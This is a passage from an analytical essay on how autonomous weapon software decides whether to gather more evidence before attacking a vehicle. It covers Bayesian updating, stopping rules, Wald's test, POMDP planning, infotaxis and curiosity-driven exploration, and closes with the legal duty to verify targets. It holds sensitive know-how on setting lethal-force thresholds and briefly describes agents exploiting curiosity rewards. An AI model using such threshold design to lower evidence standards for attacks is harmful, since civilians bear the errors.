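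Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes further and calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false". But Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, such as a blurred photograph that makes a tube more likely without establishing that there is one. The clock example is probably a minor worry for a weapon, because software can store exactly what its sensor reported. Wrong error rates and looks that disturb the scene are much more likely to cause trouble.

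### Counting one mistake twice

One positive result raises the aircraft's estimated probability of a launcher from 0.8 to 0.973. If a second photograph is also positive, the software may apply the same update again. In odds, the estimate starts at 4 to 1 in favour of a launcher, and each positive result multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds rise to 36 to 1 after the first result and 324 to 1 after the second, which is a probability of 0.997.

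That second multiplication is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in the first photograph makes a mistake in the second no more likely. Errors in two photographs of the same load of pipes from the same side are not independent. In the extreme case, the second photograph adds no information and the correct probability is still 0.973. The software would then calculate that it was wrong about 3 times in 1,000 when it was really wrong 27 times. If an attack required a probability of 0.99, the double counting would permit an attack that the evidence did not justify.

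Most cases lie somewhere in between. If the second photograph repeats the first result half the time and is independent the other half, two positive results justify a belief of 0.984, which is closer to the figure for one look than to the figure for two. The error from assuming independence grows with more photographs. After ten positive results from the same load of pipes, software that assumed independence would put the odds at about fourteen billion to one, when the correct odds would still be 36 to 1.

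Calculations often assume that measurement errors are independent because this keeps them simple. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption when they multiply the probabilities of several errors. It may be reasonable for gauges on a bridge, but two images from the same camera share a lens, a viewing angle and a recognition program. Two different sensors may also fail together if engineers trained their software on the same examples. Testers can check for shared errors by pointing the system repeatedly at lorries of known type. If it misidentifies 10% of them on the first look and the errors are independent, it should misidentify about 1% on both the first and second looks. If it misidentifies 6% on both looks, the errors are largely shared, and the software should give much less weight to a second result.

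### Attacking at the first positive result

A bad stopping rule can make a seemingly careful system dangerous, even if its looks are perfectly independent. For example, a weapon that keeps looking and attacks at the first positive result would, given enough time, attack almost every civilian lorry it watched. If each look has a 10% chance of a false positive, a lorry has a 41% chance of being attacked within five looks (1 − 0.9⁵), 65% within ten and 88% within twenty.

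The rule wrongly discards negative results. If the aircraft gets four negatives and then a positive, under the rule an attack still follows, although the probability that the vehicle is a launcher is only about 0.005. The odds start at 4 to 1 in favor of its being a launcher, each negative divides them by 9, and the positive multiplies them by 9.

A system that kept every result and attacked only above a probability of 0.909 would be far safer. Starting at 0.8, it would attack as soon as it had one more positive result than negatives. The chance of it attacking a lorry within five looks is about 11%, and would stay at about 11% however long the aircraft kept looking, because a lorry produces negative results much more often than positive ones. A reviewer who reads that a weapon "requires a positive identification" should therefore ask how many attempts it gets and what it does with negative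 results.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked for the American war effort in the 1940s, devised the sequential probability ratio test, a stopping rule that keeps all the results and sets error rates in advance. The system keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each look, it multiplies the score by the probability of that result if the object is a launcher, divided by its probability if the object is a lorry. For the aircraft's camera, a positive result multiplies the score by 9 and a negative result divides it by 9.

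People then choose how often they will tolerate each mistake. Suppose they allow the system to call a lorry a launcher 1% of the time, and to call a launcher a lorry 10% of the time. Wald's approximate limits are:

- stop and report "launcher" when the score reaches (1 − 0.10) / 0.01 = 90;
- stop and report "lorry" when the score falls to 0.10 / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.101;
- look again while the score is between the two.

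Two positive results raise the score to 81, just short of the upper limit, and a third raises it to 729. One negative result instead lowers the score to 0.111, just above the lower limit, and a second lowers it to 0.012. The aircraft therefore reports a launcher once positives outnumber negatives by three, and a lorry once negatives outnumber positives by two.

Because the score overshoots both limits, the real error rates are lower than the permitted ones. The test mistakes about 0.14% of lorries for launchers and about 1.2% of launchers for lorries. On average it needs 2.5 looks for a lorry and 3.7 for a launcher. A plan with a fixed number of looks would need four every time to meet the same permitted error rates, and would make more mistakes of both kinds. Raising the permitted rates slightly, from 1% and 10% to 1.1% and 11%, could let the aircraft stop one step sooner on each side, but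 it would then mistake lorries for launchers eight times as often. A reviewer should therefore ask for the actual stopping points as well as the error rates in the specification.

Wald's test has two limitations. It assumes independent errors, so ten photographs of the same pipes would distort its result just as badly. It also doesn't account for how common launchers are. In the area with 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, with error rates of exactly 1% for lorries and 10% for launchers, the test would report 9 launchers correctly and about 10 lorries wrongly, so more than half of its "launcher" reports would be false. Even a score of 729 would justify a belief of only 0.88 in that area, below the break-even point of 0.909. In the invented case, where the belief starts at 0.8, the same score justifies 0.9997. The test can determine when to stop looking, but the decision to attack must also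 use the starting probability.

### The cost of waiting

The discussion so far has left out the fuel and time that each look uses. Fuel is easy to include by subtracting it from the value of the look, but time is harder because the situation may change before the result arrives.

In *Normative Engineering Risk Management Systems*, Regan (1993) works through this problem for gas leaks on offshore oil platforms. The project followed the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, which killed more than 160 people. After an alarm, the operators have to decide how much of the platform to shut down. Tests could show where the leak is and how bad it is, but while the operators wait for the results, a small leak may become a complete break, and either may ignite. Regan's design therefore estimates how the leak will have developed by the time the test results arrive, and values the tests by the decision the operators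 could make then.

By the same method, time pressure can justify attacking without another look at 0.95, but not at 0.8. At 0.95, the aircraft gains an average of 4.5 by attacking at once and 8.05 by looking first. If the vehicle may drive out of reach during the look, the gain from looking shrinks in proportion, and attacking at once becomes the better choice when the chance of losing the vehicle exceeds about 44%. At 0.8, attacking without the look is worth −12 however little time is left, so if there is no time to look, the aircraft should let the vehicle go.

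That conclusion depends on counting a missed launcher as 0. If the designers instead assume that a launcher left alone will fire its missile, and score that as −50, the break-even point for an attack drops from 0.909 to 0.625. An aircraft that estimates a 0.8 probability of a launcher and cannot look again will then attack, although one in five such vehicles is a lorry. If it can look again, it should still do so when the launcher is unlikely to fire in the meantime. Once the chance of the launcher firing first exceeds about 31%, the calculation favours an immediate attack. Whoever sets the value of a missed target therefore largely decides how careful the weapon will be, and that value may not appear near the part of the specification that covers target identification.

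### What the system does if doubt remains

The stopping rule has to specify what happens when the looks must end because the fuel runs out, the vehicle being watched reaches a tunnel or the radio link fails. Devitt imagines a drone that normally confirms a target in three ways: by its own image recognition, through a human operator and from other intelligence. If the links fail and only the images remain, they might not be sufficient grounds for an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. Under that rule, losing a check makes the system more cautious. A program that calculates with whatever evidence is left has no such safeguard, since the probability it has calculated for the target may already be high when the link fails.

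Regan suggests analysing a short period first and shutting the platform down immediately if the analysis recommends a full shutdown. This is sensible for a platform because shutting down is the safe choice, even though it halts production. For a weapon, the safe choice is usually to hold fire, because the aircraft can attack later if better evidence arrives but cannot undo an attack. If a designer replaced "shut down" with "attack" in Regan's rule, it would favour the unsafe choice.

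The software may still penalize holding fire, because the designers of a loitering munition that cannot be recovered may count an unused one as wasted. If they set the penalty at 20, the break-even point falls to 0.73 and the munition attacks at 0.8 without any new evidence. This drop might occur only near the end of the flight, when there is no chance of finding another target, so a test that covered only the first ten minutes would miss it. A reviewer should check whether the attack threshold changes as fuel runs low, and whether anyone intended that.

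### Prices and thresholds

Many people would object to the whole calculation because nobody should assign a value to a lorry driver's life, least of all ten times the value of a launcher. The objection is practical as well as moral, because the calculation requires less certainty when the target is more valuable. A driver's protection would therefore depend on how much the attacker valued destroying what his lorry resembled. If destroying the launcher were worth 50 instead of 10, the break-even point would fall from 0.909 to 0.67, and if it were worth 100, to 0.5.

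The alternative is a fixed threshold, such as "never attack below 0.99", whatever the target is worth. Devitt proposes a loosely similar rule, under which a drone could navigate and classify images using graded probabilities, accepting some uncertainty, but would have to meet a stricter standard of knowledge, with appropriate human input, before using lethal force. The level of certainty the law requires is a separate question.

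People who favor assigning numerical values to harms and benefits can point out that a threshold also implies such values. In any single decision, a system that attacks only at a probability of 0.99 or higher acts as if a wrong attack were 99 times as bad as a correct one is good. But with a fixed threshold, that ratio stays the same however valuable the target is, which is what people who object to trading lives for targets want.

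The threshold creates a different problem, however, because the system still needs a way to choose between looks. Without penalties for errors, the obvious method is to value each look by its chance of taking the belief across the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, the belief is 0.8, and the camera has two settings. The strict setting, used so far, gives positive results for 90% of launchers and 10% of lorries. The lenient setting gives them for 99% of launchers and 15% of lorries. A positive result takes the belief above 0.95 on either setting, to 0.973 on the strict one and 0.963 on the lenient one. But the chance of a positive result is 74% on the strict setting and 82% on the lenient one, so the program would choose the lenient setting and wrongly attack three lorries per 100 vehicles instead of two. With the original penalties for errors, it would have chosen the strict setting,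 which has a value of 5.2, compared with 4.9 for the lenient one.

Above the threshold, such a program has a reason not to look again, because it already has permission to attack and another look could only take that away. At 0.96, a look with the strict setting would cut wrong attacks from 4 per 100 vehicles to 0.4, but it would also lower the chance of being allowed to attack from 100% to 87%, so the program would score the look as a loss. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, since the program is designed to reach a set level of belief rather than a good result.

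The rules could reduce these faults without going back to assigning numerical values to lives. They could require a minimum set of looks even when the belief is already above the threshold, and could limit the share of lorries that any permitted sequence of looks may wrongly identify, as Wald's test does. The program could then choose among the sequences that meet both conditions according to how much fuel and time they use. The people who set the limits would still have to weigh lives against targets, but the software would not.

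A threshold for each attack also doesn't limit the total number of mistakes. With a threshold of 0.99 and accurate probabilities, a thousand attacks could still hit ten lorries. Devitt expects people to demand far greater competence from an autonomous weapon than from a human operator in the same conditions, because a single fault could repeat across hundreds or thousands of copies. Those copies would share their errors, so the ten lorries might all be the same model and all be hit in the same week.

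## Planning a series of observations

Sometimes the aircraft's best next action gives it no new information but puts it in a better position for the action after that. Suppose the software still gives the vehicle a 0.8 probability of being a launcher, and the aircraft has time for two more actions before the vehicle reaches a tunnel. From where it is, the aircraft can photograph the vehicle's front, which gives a positive result for 90% of launchers and 30% of lorries. With the values from the earlier calculation (10 for hitting a launcher, −100 for hitting a lorry and 0 for holding fire), this photograph is worth 1.2. The aircraft could instead fly behind a warehouse, which blocks its view, and then photograph the vehicle's bed from the north. That photograph is worth 5.2, because it gives a positive result for the same share of launchers but only 10% of lorries.

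Software that compares single actions photographs the front of the warehouse, because flying north behind the building has no value on its own. After that photograph, it is too late to fly north, and a second photograph of the front would mostly repeat the errors of the first. Software that compares pairs of actions flies north because it also counts the value of the action that follows.

Planning ahead matters even when position is irrelevant. When the probability that a vehicle is a launcher is 0.99, a single look with error rates of 10% doesn't help, because the earlier calculation showed that the aircraft attacks whatever the result. Two negative results with independent errors would lower the probability to 0.55, and the aircraft would hold fire. So the better plan is to look once, and look again if the result is negative. Among 10,000 vehicles rated at 0.99, this plan attacks 19 of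 the 100 lorries instead of all of them, and misses 99 of the 9,900 launchers.

| Probability of a launcher beforehand | Value of one look | Value of a plan with up to two looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 3.55 |
| 0.80 | 5.2 | 6.28 |
| 0.95 | 3.55 | 3.96 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.71 |

Software that values one look at a time never finds the plans in the top and bottom rows, because it gives the first look a value of zero, subtracts the fuel it would use, and decides without looking. At 0.5 it therefore abandons a vehicle it could have identified, and at 0.99 it attacks too early. A reviewer should ask how many steps ahead the software plans and what it does when no single look seems worthwhile.

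### The parts of the decision process

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and researchers have since applied it to aircraft collision avoidance and to the conservation of Sumatran tigers, which are hard to detect. "Partially observable" means that the system cannot see the true state directly. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, whatever led up to them. For the circling aircraft, the parts are:

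- States: everything about the situation that matters, such as whether the vehicle is a launcher or a lorry, where it is, where the aircraft is and how much fuel remains.
- Actions: attack, leave, fly to another position, take a photograph or ask the operator.
- Transition probabilities: how likely each action is to change the state. While the aircraft flies north, for example, the vehicle may drive off.
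- Observations: the results the system may receive, with the probability of each result in each state.
- Rewards: a number for each action in each state, such as the values above for hitting a launcher or a lorry, and a small negative number for using fuel.
- Belief: the system's current probabilities for the states. It sums up the whole history, so the software does not have to store every past photograph to plan the next one.

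The solution is the policy with the highest expected total reward. The equation that defines it takes one step at a time:

V(b) = max<sub>a</sub> [R(b, a) + Σ<sub>o</sub> P(o | b, a) V(b′)]

V(b) is the highest reward the system can expect from belief b onwards. R(b, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and b′ is the belief that follows if action a produces observation o. Taking a photograph has an immediate reward of zero, or slightly below zero if fuel is counted, so any value it has comes from the second term.

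In the vehicle example, the belief starts at 0.5 and two looks remain. A positive first result raises the belief to 0.9, and the remaining look is then worth 7.1 because a second positive result would justify an attack. A negative first result lowers the belief to 0.1, and the remaining look is then worth nothing because no single result could justify an attack. Both results are equally likely, so the plan is worth 3.55, all of which comes from an attack that may follow two steps later.

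The policy gathers exactly as much information as the later rewards justify, because the equation does not treat information gathering as a separate kind of action or reward caution for its own sake. The family behind the vehicle affects where the camera points only if the designers included the family in both the states and the rewards, however many steps ahead the software plans.

### Why software takes shortcuts

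With two kinds of vehicle and one camera, the belief is a single number, and an ordinary computer can solve the equation. The problem becomes harder when the system also has to decide where to go. Loisy and Eloy (2021), in *Searching for a source without gradients*, studied a searcher looking for a hidden source of odour on a grid. The searcher can move in four directions, and each move has at least three possible outcomes, so every step multiplies the number of possible histories by 12. After ten steps there are about 62 billion. After 100 steps, even on a 10 by 10 grid, there are more histories than atoms in the observable universe. If the number of steps has no limit, some versions of the problem are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

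The shortcut that needs the least computation is to choose the best next look, then repeat the calculation with the new belief. This is called a greedy or myopic policy. The software can also try every sequence of a few actions, though the work grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Regan's design for oil platforms starts from single tests and repeatedly extends the most promising sequence, so it has a usable plan whenever time runs out. It also excludes tests that fail experts' criteria, which greatly reduces the calculation. For a weapon, those criteria would be a natural place to exclude the rooftop pass, but they could just as easily exclude a question to the operator.

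The program can also use simulation, drawing possible states at random from its belief, trying different actions in each one and averaging the results. This works well for common events but badly for rare ones. If the probability that a vehicle is not a lorry is 0.99, a thousand simulated vehicles would include only about ten lorries, so the estimate of what happens to them would be rough. Engineers can also train a neural network on many simulated searches until it estimates the value of each belief directly. Most of the calculation then takes place before the flight, but a reviewer can no longer read the rule for choosing actions.

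A system could also ignore the value of information and act on its best guess. Loisy and Eloy tested four simple rules of roughly this kind, including one that always makes the move most likely to find the source immediately. All four were unreliable, typically failing in more than 1% of searches and sometimes in more than 10%, because the searcher strayed off course when detections were few or got stuck in a loop.

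### When one look at a time is nearly the best

Greedy choice works well when each further look adds less than the one before. In the submarine search described earlier, the target is in cell A with probability 0.7 or in cell B with probability 0.3, and a look at the correct cell finds it with probability 0.6. The first look at A adds 42 percentage points to the plan's chance of success, the second about 17 and the third about 7. The first look at B adds 18 and the second about 7. A planner with three looks who always takes the largest addition will choose A, then B, then A, for a total chance of 77%, the highest possible with three looks.

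This allocation of effort assumes that the searcher can move between the two cells instantly. If the search aircraft needs time to cross between them, A, A, B is better than A, B, A because it needs only one crossing, but the greedy planner would not take this into account.

Mathematicians call this kind of diminishing return submodularity. A result from 1978 by Nemhauser and colleagues guarantees that greedy choice then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for the same number of choices, provided that an extra choice never does harm. It covers plans that somebody fixes in advance. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended it to plans in which each choice depends on earlier results. Their condition is:

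Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

Here Δ(e | ψ) is the expected gain from look e after the results ψ, and ψ′ contains the same results and possibly more. The condition is that the expected gain from a look never rises as results come in. Golovin and Krause give the example of sensors that may fail when installed. The planner places one, sees whether it works, and then chooses where to put the next. The condition holds if the aim is to cover as much area as possible, so placing each sensor where it adds the most expected coverage achieves at least 63% of what the best plan would.

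A greedy planner that takes twice as many looks as the best plan gets at least 86% of that plan's value. With an equal number of looks, the guarantee falls gradually as the planner's estimates of the gains get worse. If it misjudges the gains by up to a factor of two, perhaps because its starting probabilities are wrong, the guaranteed share is 39%. Golovin and Krause also show that, under standard assumptions about what computers can do efficiently, no fast method can guarantee more than 63% for all such problems.

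The decision about the launcher does not meet the condition, because one look can raise the value of the next. At 0.5, the first look is worth nothing, but after one positive result the next is worth 7.1. Golovin and Krause give the extreme example of a treasure hunt whose clues reveal the location only when combined. They prove that, for problems that don't meet the condition, no fast method can in general guarantee even a fixed share of the best result. Their theory also does not directly cover actions that change what the system is observing, such as a low pass that makes the driver move.

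The guarantee could therefore apply when a camera searches an area but not when the same camera helps to decide on an attack. If a supplier cites the theorem, the reviewer should ask which quantity has diminishing returns.

### Information gain and infotaxis

Software often avoids valuing later decisions at all and simply tries to reduce its uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

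H(b) = −Σ<sub>s</sub> b(s) log<sub>2</sub> b(s)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s. An even chance between two states has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. A vehicle with a 0.8 probability of being a launcher has 0.72 bits. The information gain of an action is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

G(b, a) = H(b) − Σ<sub>o</sub> P(o | b, a) H(b′)

After the look with error rates of 10%, the average entropy is 0.36 bits, so the gain is also 0.36 bits. A particular result can still increase the uncertainty. A negative one lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.31, which is closer to an even chance, so the entropy rises to 0.89 bits.

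*'Infotaxis' as a strategy for searching without gradients* (Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman, 2007) builds a search method on this quantity. Moths find their mates by smell, but moving air breaks a scent into scattered patches, so a searcher cannot simply go where the smell is stronger. With infotaxis, the searcher keeps a map of where the source may be and updates it after every step, whether or not it detects the scent. It then moves to a neighbouring cell or stays still, whichever has the highest expected information gain. Part of that gain comes from the chance that the source is in the next cell, since finding it would remove all uncertainty about its location. The rest comes from the detections the searcher can expect there, even if the source is somewhere else.

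In simulations on a 512 by 512 grid, the average search time for large starting distances grew in proportion to the distance. Vergassola and his colleagues also simulated searches through images of dye in a real turbulent flow. Detections came in clusters, but the method treated each one as independent, so the searcher spiralled around places where it had just found dye. The search took about twice as long as it would have with independent detections. In the aircraft, the same mistake of treating repeated evidence as new could lead to an unjustified attack.

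Loisy and Eloy later tested infotaxis in spaces of one to four dimensions. In almost every case it failed in fewer than one search in 1,000, far less often than the rules that acted on the best guess. They explain that reducing uncertainty usually helps because a searcher needs to be fairly certain where the source is to choose its moves well. But reducing uncertainty is not the same as finding the source quickly. When detections were very informative, the searcher could work out the source's exact position from a distance. Its uncertainty was then zero, so no move could reduce it further, and the searcher was, in their word, "lost". An extra rule to go to the source once its position is certain would fix this.

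A more common fault is that infotaxis collects too much. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) attributes to it an "often excessive tendency towards safety", where "safety" means exploring further instead of acting on what the searcher already has. Loisy and Eloy reduced this fault by including distance. They estimate the remaining search time as

D + 2<sup>H − 1</sup> − ½

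where D is the average distance to the source. With 3 bits of uncertainty, the source could be in any of about 8 cells, and checking them one at a time would take 3.5 steps on average. Moves that reduce the logarithm of this estimate shortened the average search by 10–50% in one dimension, 5–15% in two and 2–3% in three. However, when detections were very rare, the searcher could return to its starting point and stay trapped there.

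Planning several steps ahead for information gain had mixed results. It shortened the search by 40% in the smallest one-dimensional space, but in one two-dimensional test, planning five steps ahead gave slower searches than planning one. More calculation may not help if the software is maximising the wrong quantity. A neural network that learned from simulated searches came closest to the best possible policy, with searches 20–50% shorter than infotaxis in one dimension and 5–15% shorter in two. Loisy and Eloy did not train it in three dimensions because of the amount of computing required. Their short formula did almost as well in the cases they compared, and reviewers can inspect a formula much more easily than a network.

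### The colour of the lorry

Infotaxis performs well partly because the searcher is uncertain only about the thing it needs to find. The aircraft may be uncertain about many things. Suppose the vehicle has a 0.8 probability of being a launcher and is equally likely to be green or grey, and its colour has nothing to do with whether it is a launcher. Checking the colour yields 1 bit, while checking whether the vehicle is a launcher yields at most 0.72 bits on average, so software that maximises bits will check the colour.

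With a real camera, the difference is larger. A clear photograph shows the colour with certainty, which provides the full bit of information but has no value for the decision. The look that helps to identify a launcher provides only 0.36 bits, although its value for the decision is 5.2. Reading a six-digit number plate would provide about 20 bits if every number were equally likely.

Designers can prevent this by counting only uncertainty about the type of vehicle. But information gain still gives equal weight to mistaking a lorry for a launcher and mistaking a launcher for a lorry. Suppose the probability that a vehicle is a launcher is 0.5, and the aircraft has two cameras. The daylight camera gives a positive result for every launcher and for 20% of lorries. The infrared camera gives a positive result for 80% of launchers and for no lorries. A look with either camera offers 0.61 bits,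 so information gain provides no reason to choose one over the other. But a positive result from the daylight camera raises the probability of a launcher only to 0.83, which is too low for an attack, so that look is worth nothing. A positive result from the infrared camera raises it to 1, and that look is worth 4.

Information gain also provides no natural stopping point, because another imperfect look would usually add at least a fraction of a bit. Somebody has to decide how much fuel, delay or danger to accept for each bit, and that number has no obvious connection with the harm a wrong attack would do. Counting bits makes more sense in surveillance, when nobody knows yet what decision the information will serve. The aircraft's decision is known, so a reviewer who reads that its software "maximises information" should ask what the information is about and which decision it could change.

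### Curiosity and the noisy television

A system that learns from reward, usually called an agent, may have the opposite problem of reaching its goal so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore often add a bonus for exploring. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed basing the bonus on how badly the agent predicts what it will observe next. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) explains that this bonus sends the agent to places where its model of the world is unreliable.

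The bonus can be very effective. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents on Atari video games without rewarding them for points. In about three-quarters of the games, one version of the bonus still produced higher scores than random play. In a maze of nine rooms, agents rewarded only at the goal never found it, while agents that also received the curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

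An agent can predict badly because it has not yet learned a pattern or because there is no pattern. To test the second case, the researchers added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random. The agent could not predict the changes, so they kept earning it a bonus. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that watching the television adds no value of information but earns the highest curiosity reward, because the prediction error never falls.

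Real sensors produce plenty of such noise. If engineers trained the aircraft's camera controller with this bonus, it might learn to watch sunlight glittering on a pond instead of the vehicle. The *Large-Scale Study* also warns that this can happen without true randomness, because a weak model or a partial view can make ordinary events look unpredictable. The camera might then stay on a crowded market because the software predicts crowds poorly.

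*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes attempts to solve the problem. One popular method ignores anything that the agent's actions do not affect. This should work for a television that runs by itself, but not for one the agent can operate with a remote control, because the agent's actions then affect the noise. The method would fail for the same reason if one of the aircraft's zoom settings filled the image with random grain.

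### Newer tests and their limits

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still describes the problem as open. In one of its tests, an agent controls a simulated car in a valley. The researchers divide all the car's combinations of position and speed into 100 groups and count how many the agent visits. They then add an action that freezes the car and returns random readings. Their method rewards the agent for learning progress, which is the model's expected error before its last update minus its error now. Pure noise should bring no reward, since practice does not improve the predictions.

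| What earns the bonus | Groups visited without noise | Groups visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors about things the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Novelty, as measured with a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The method that rewards learning progress was the least impaired by noise, but without noise it explored less than several others. Its lead in the noisy test is also uncertain, because Hou and colleagues ran each method only five times and the results for learning progress had a standard deviation of nearly 15 percentage points. The drop from 90.9% to 12.8% is much too large to be explained by such variation between runs.

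An agent can waste a lot of time on noise without a matching drop in its success rate. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent that received a bonus for novelty with one that learned to reach a given goal. Adding a noisy television reduced success by about 11% for the novelty agent and 8% for the other, but the novelty agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the television room. It also visited 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for the other agent, because the television had created many new states unrelated to the task. A supplier could present that 91% as evidence of a thorough search. For the aircraft, a reviewer would learn more from a record of where the camera pointed and for how long.

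Bhaskara and Wang try to remove the noise from the bonus directly. A second network, the critic, estimates the lowest error that the model could reach in each situation, and the agent's bonus is the model's current error minus that estimate. If the critic estimates that an error of 5 cannot be reduced, the bonus is zero. If it estimates that an error of 3 could fall to 1, the bonus is 2. The critic only has to learn how hard a situation is to predict, not what will happen, so it can become useful before the main model does. In a simulated grid with predictable and random areas, this method produced a more accurate model, and produced it faster, than rewards for raw error, novelty or rarely visited places. The grid was deliberately simple, and the comparison left out methods that use several models, such as the disagreement method in the table.

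Both repairs reward the agent for improving its predictions, whether or not the improvement helps with a decision. If a bus passes the vehicle, for example, the aircraft would earn a bonus for watching the bus stop until its software had learned the timetable.

The critic could also steer the camera away from objects the software recognises poorly. Bhaskara and Wang note that when a model's size is limited, the estimated lowest error includes whatever the model cannot learn as well as true randomness. They consider this an efficient use of the model, which it may be during training. But suppose the aircraft's model can never learn how mobile cranes look from different angles. Its errors about cranes would then count as noise, and the bonus for looking at one would disappear, even though the aircraft should look again at such a vehicle or ask the operator.

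## Checking the search against the legal duty to verify a target

Software that stops searching because another photograph isn't worth the fuel may stop before the legal duty to verify the target has been met. The main rule is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids the attack. The rule is also part of customary law, so it binds states that never joined the treaty.

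An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A missile launcher qualifies by nature, while a lorry can qualify through its use. A lorry is a lawful target while it carries shells to a gun battery, but normally stops being one when it goes back to carrying flour. The circling aircraft's software distinguishes only launchers from lorries, so it cannot represent this change in a lorry's legal status.

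The duty to verify applies to the particular object being attacked. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, points out that knowing mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class doesn't show that the thing a sensor has detected is a launcher and not a lorry. The Yugoslavia tribunal has taken the same view. When it tried a commander for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it found no credible intelligence about the specific target, so it rejected the claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. In a later case, its appeal judges refused to accept that the kind of zone attacks fell in made them lawful. A commander therefore can't designate an area as military and let the aircraft treat every vehicle inside it as a target.

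During the treaty negotiations, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry this duty. The British manual now applies it to anyone with some discretion over how to carry out an attack, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. That would include an operator who launches the aircraft and chooses its search area. The duty less clearly covers an engineer who set the attack threshold years earlier, although the threshold affects every later attack.

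### The four parts of verification

The Article lists no steps because its drafters wanted each armed force to work out the details. Sari finds four parts in it.

The attacker has to gather information about the object and the situation around it. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders necessarily base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. For the aircraft, those sources could include unexamined footage in its memory, another drone's camera and the operator. If the planning software cannot ask the operator, it may leave out a source that the attacker is legally expected to use.

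The attacker must also judge how reliable the information is. The first feasible precaution listed in the American manual is a review of the information's accuracy and reliability, and the Danish manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another. Ten photographs of the same load of pipes would not meet the Danish requirement, no matter how much they raised the calculated probability.

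Legal characterisation means applying the law's categories to the facts. A probability of 0.99 that the vehicle is a launcher is a finding of fact. Before the software can act on it, somebody has to reach the legal conclusion that an enemy launcher is a military objective.

The last part, which Sari calls individuation, is confirming that the object about to be struck is the one the evidence is about. If the vehicle drives under a bridge with two similar ones, the aircraft's camera may then follow a lorry by mistake, even though the aircraft has excellent evidence about a launcher.

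These checks continue until the attack. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters, which stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. Under the Norwegian manual, attackers who lose sight of a person must identify that person again, and the same reasoning would apply to a vehicle that comes out of a tunnel. In NATO's procedures for planned attacks, the legal decision may come days or weeks before the strike and rests on a file about the target. The duty is complete only when someone matches the file to the actual object immediately before firing.

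### Whether a machine that can look longer must do so

The word "feasible" was a compromise. One early draft would have required attackers to ensure that they had identified their targets as military objectives. British delegates thought this unrealistic. Belgian delegates distinguished a duty to use certain means from a duty to achieve a certain result, and the conference chose a duty of means. An attacker who does everything feasible to verify a target therefore doesn't break this rule by mistakenly hitting a lorry, but one who checks carelessly may still break it even if the target turns out to be a launcher.

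States have since explained "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. According to Sari, the military considerations include the risk to an attacker's own forces in gathering more information, other demands on scarce reconnaissance, and the weapons available. New Zealand's manual adds the completeness and reliability of the information already held. Time also matters, because an attacker can lose almost the whole military advantage if a check takes too long.

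An expendable aircraft has no pilot who could die flying low for a better view, so the most persuasive reason for not looking again largely disappears. Another look would still use fuel and time, put the aircraft at risk and keep its camera from other tasks. If these drawbacks are small and the look could help to settle what the object is, the duty to do everything feasible should normally require it. Sari cites two related arguments. Kimberley Trapp argues that the duty obliges states to develop means of gathering information in proportion to their resources, and William Boothby argues that an attacker should send a crewed mission if it can meet the duty and an autonomous one can't.

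Suppose the vehicle is parked, its probability of being a launcher is 0.95, and the aircraft has an hour's fuel. In the earlier calculation, one look cut wrong attacks from 5 to 0.5 per 100 vehicles. It also spared 9.5 launchers, which is a military disadvantage, but the aircraft has enough fuel to look at those vehicles again. An operator who skipped the look would need a better reason than that the probability had passed the software's threshold, because Article 57 governs the effort made to verify a target as well as the certainty reached. A program that counts further looks as a loss once it has permission to attack is therefore badly suited to this duty, even if its threshold is high.

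The duty to verify a target does not require a weapon to keep looking indefinitely. It may have reason to stop because the vehicle is about to enter the tunnel, troops under fire need the camera, a lower pass would endanger people on the street, or a fourth photograph from the same angle would add almost nothing. A shortage of fuel is also a reason to stop looking, but it is hard to see why it should make weaker evidence sufficient for an attack. It would be difficult to justify a loitering munition that requires less evidence to attack towards the end of its flight merely because its designers count an unused munition as wasted.

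### How certain the attacker must be

No treaty gives a number for the certainty an attacker needs. The strictest wording comes from a 1987 commentary on the Protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The other standards in the table come from national manuals, as Sari reports them, and from an article by Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, whose view Sari prefers. The last column applies each standard to the vehicle with a 0.8 probability of being a launcher.

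| Source | Standard | The vehicle at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Seek more information even if the doubt is slight | Look again |
| United Kingdom | Give the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial | Depends on whether one chance in five is substantial |
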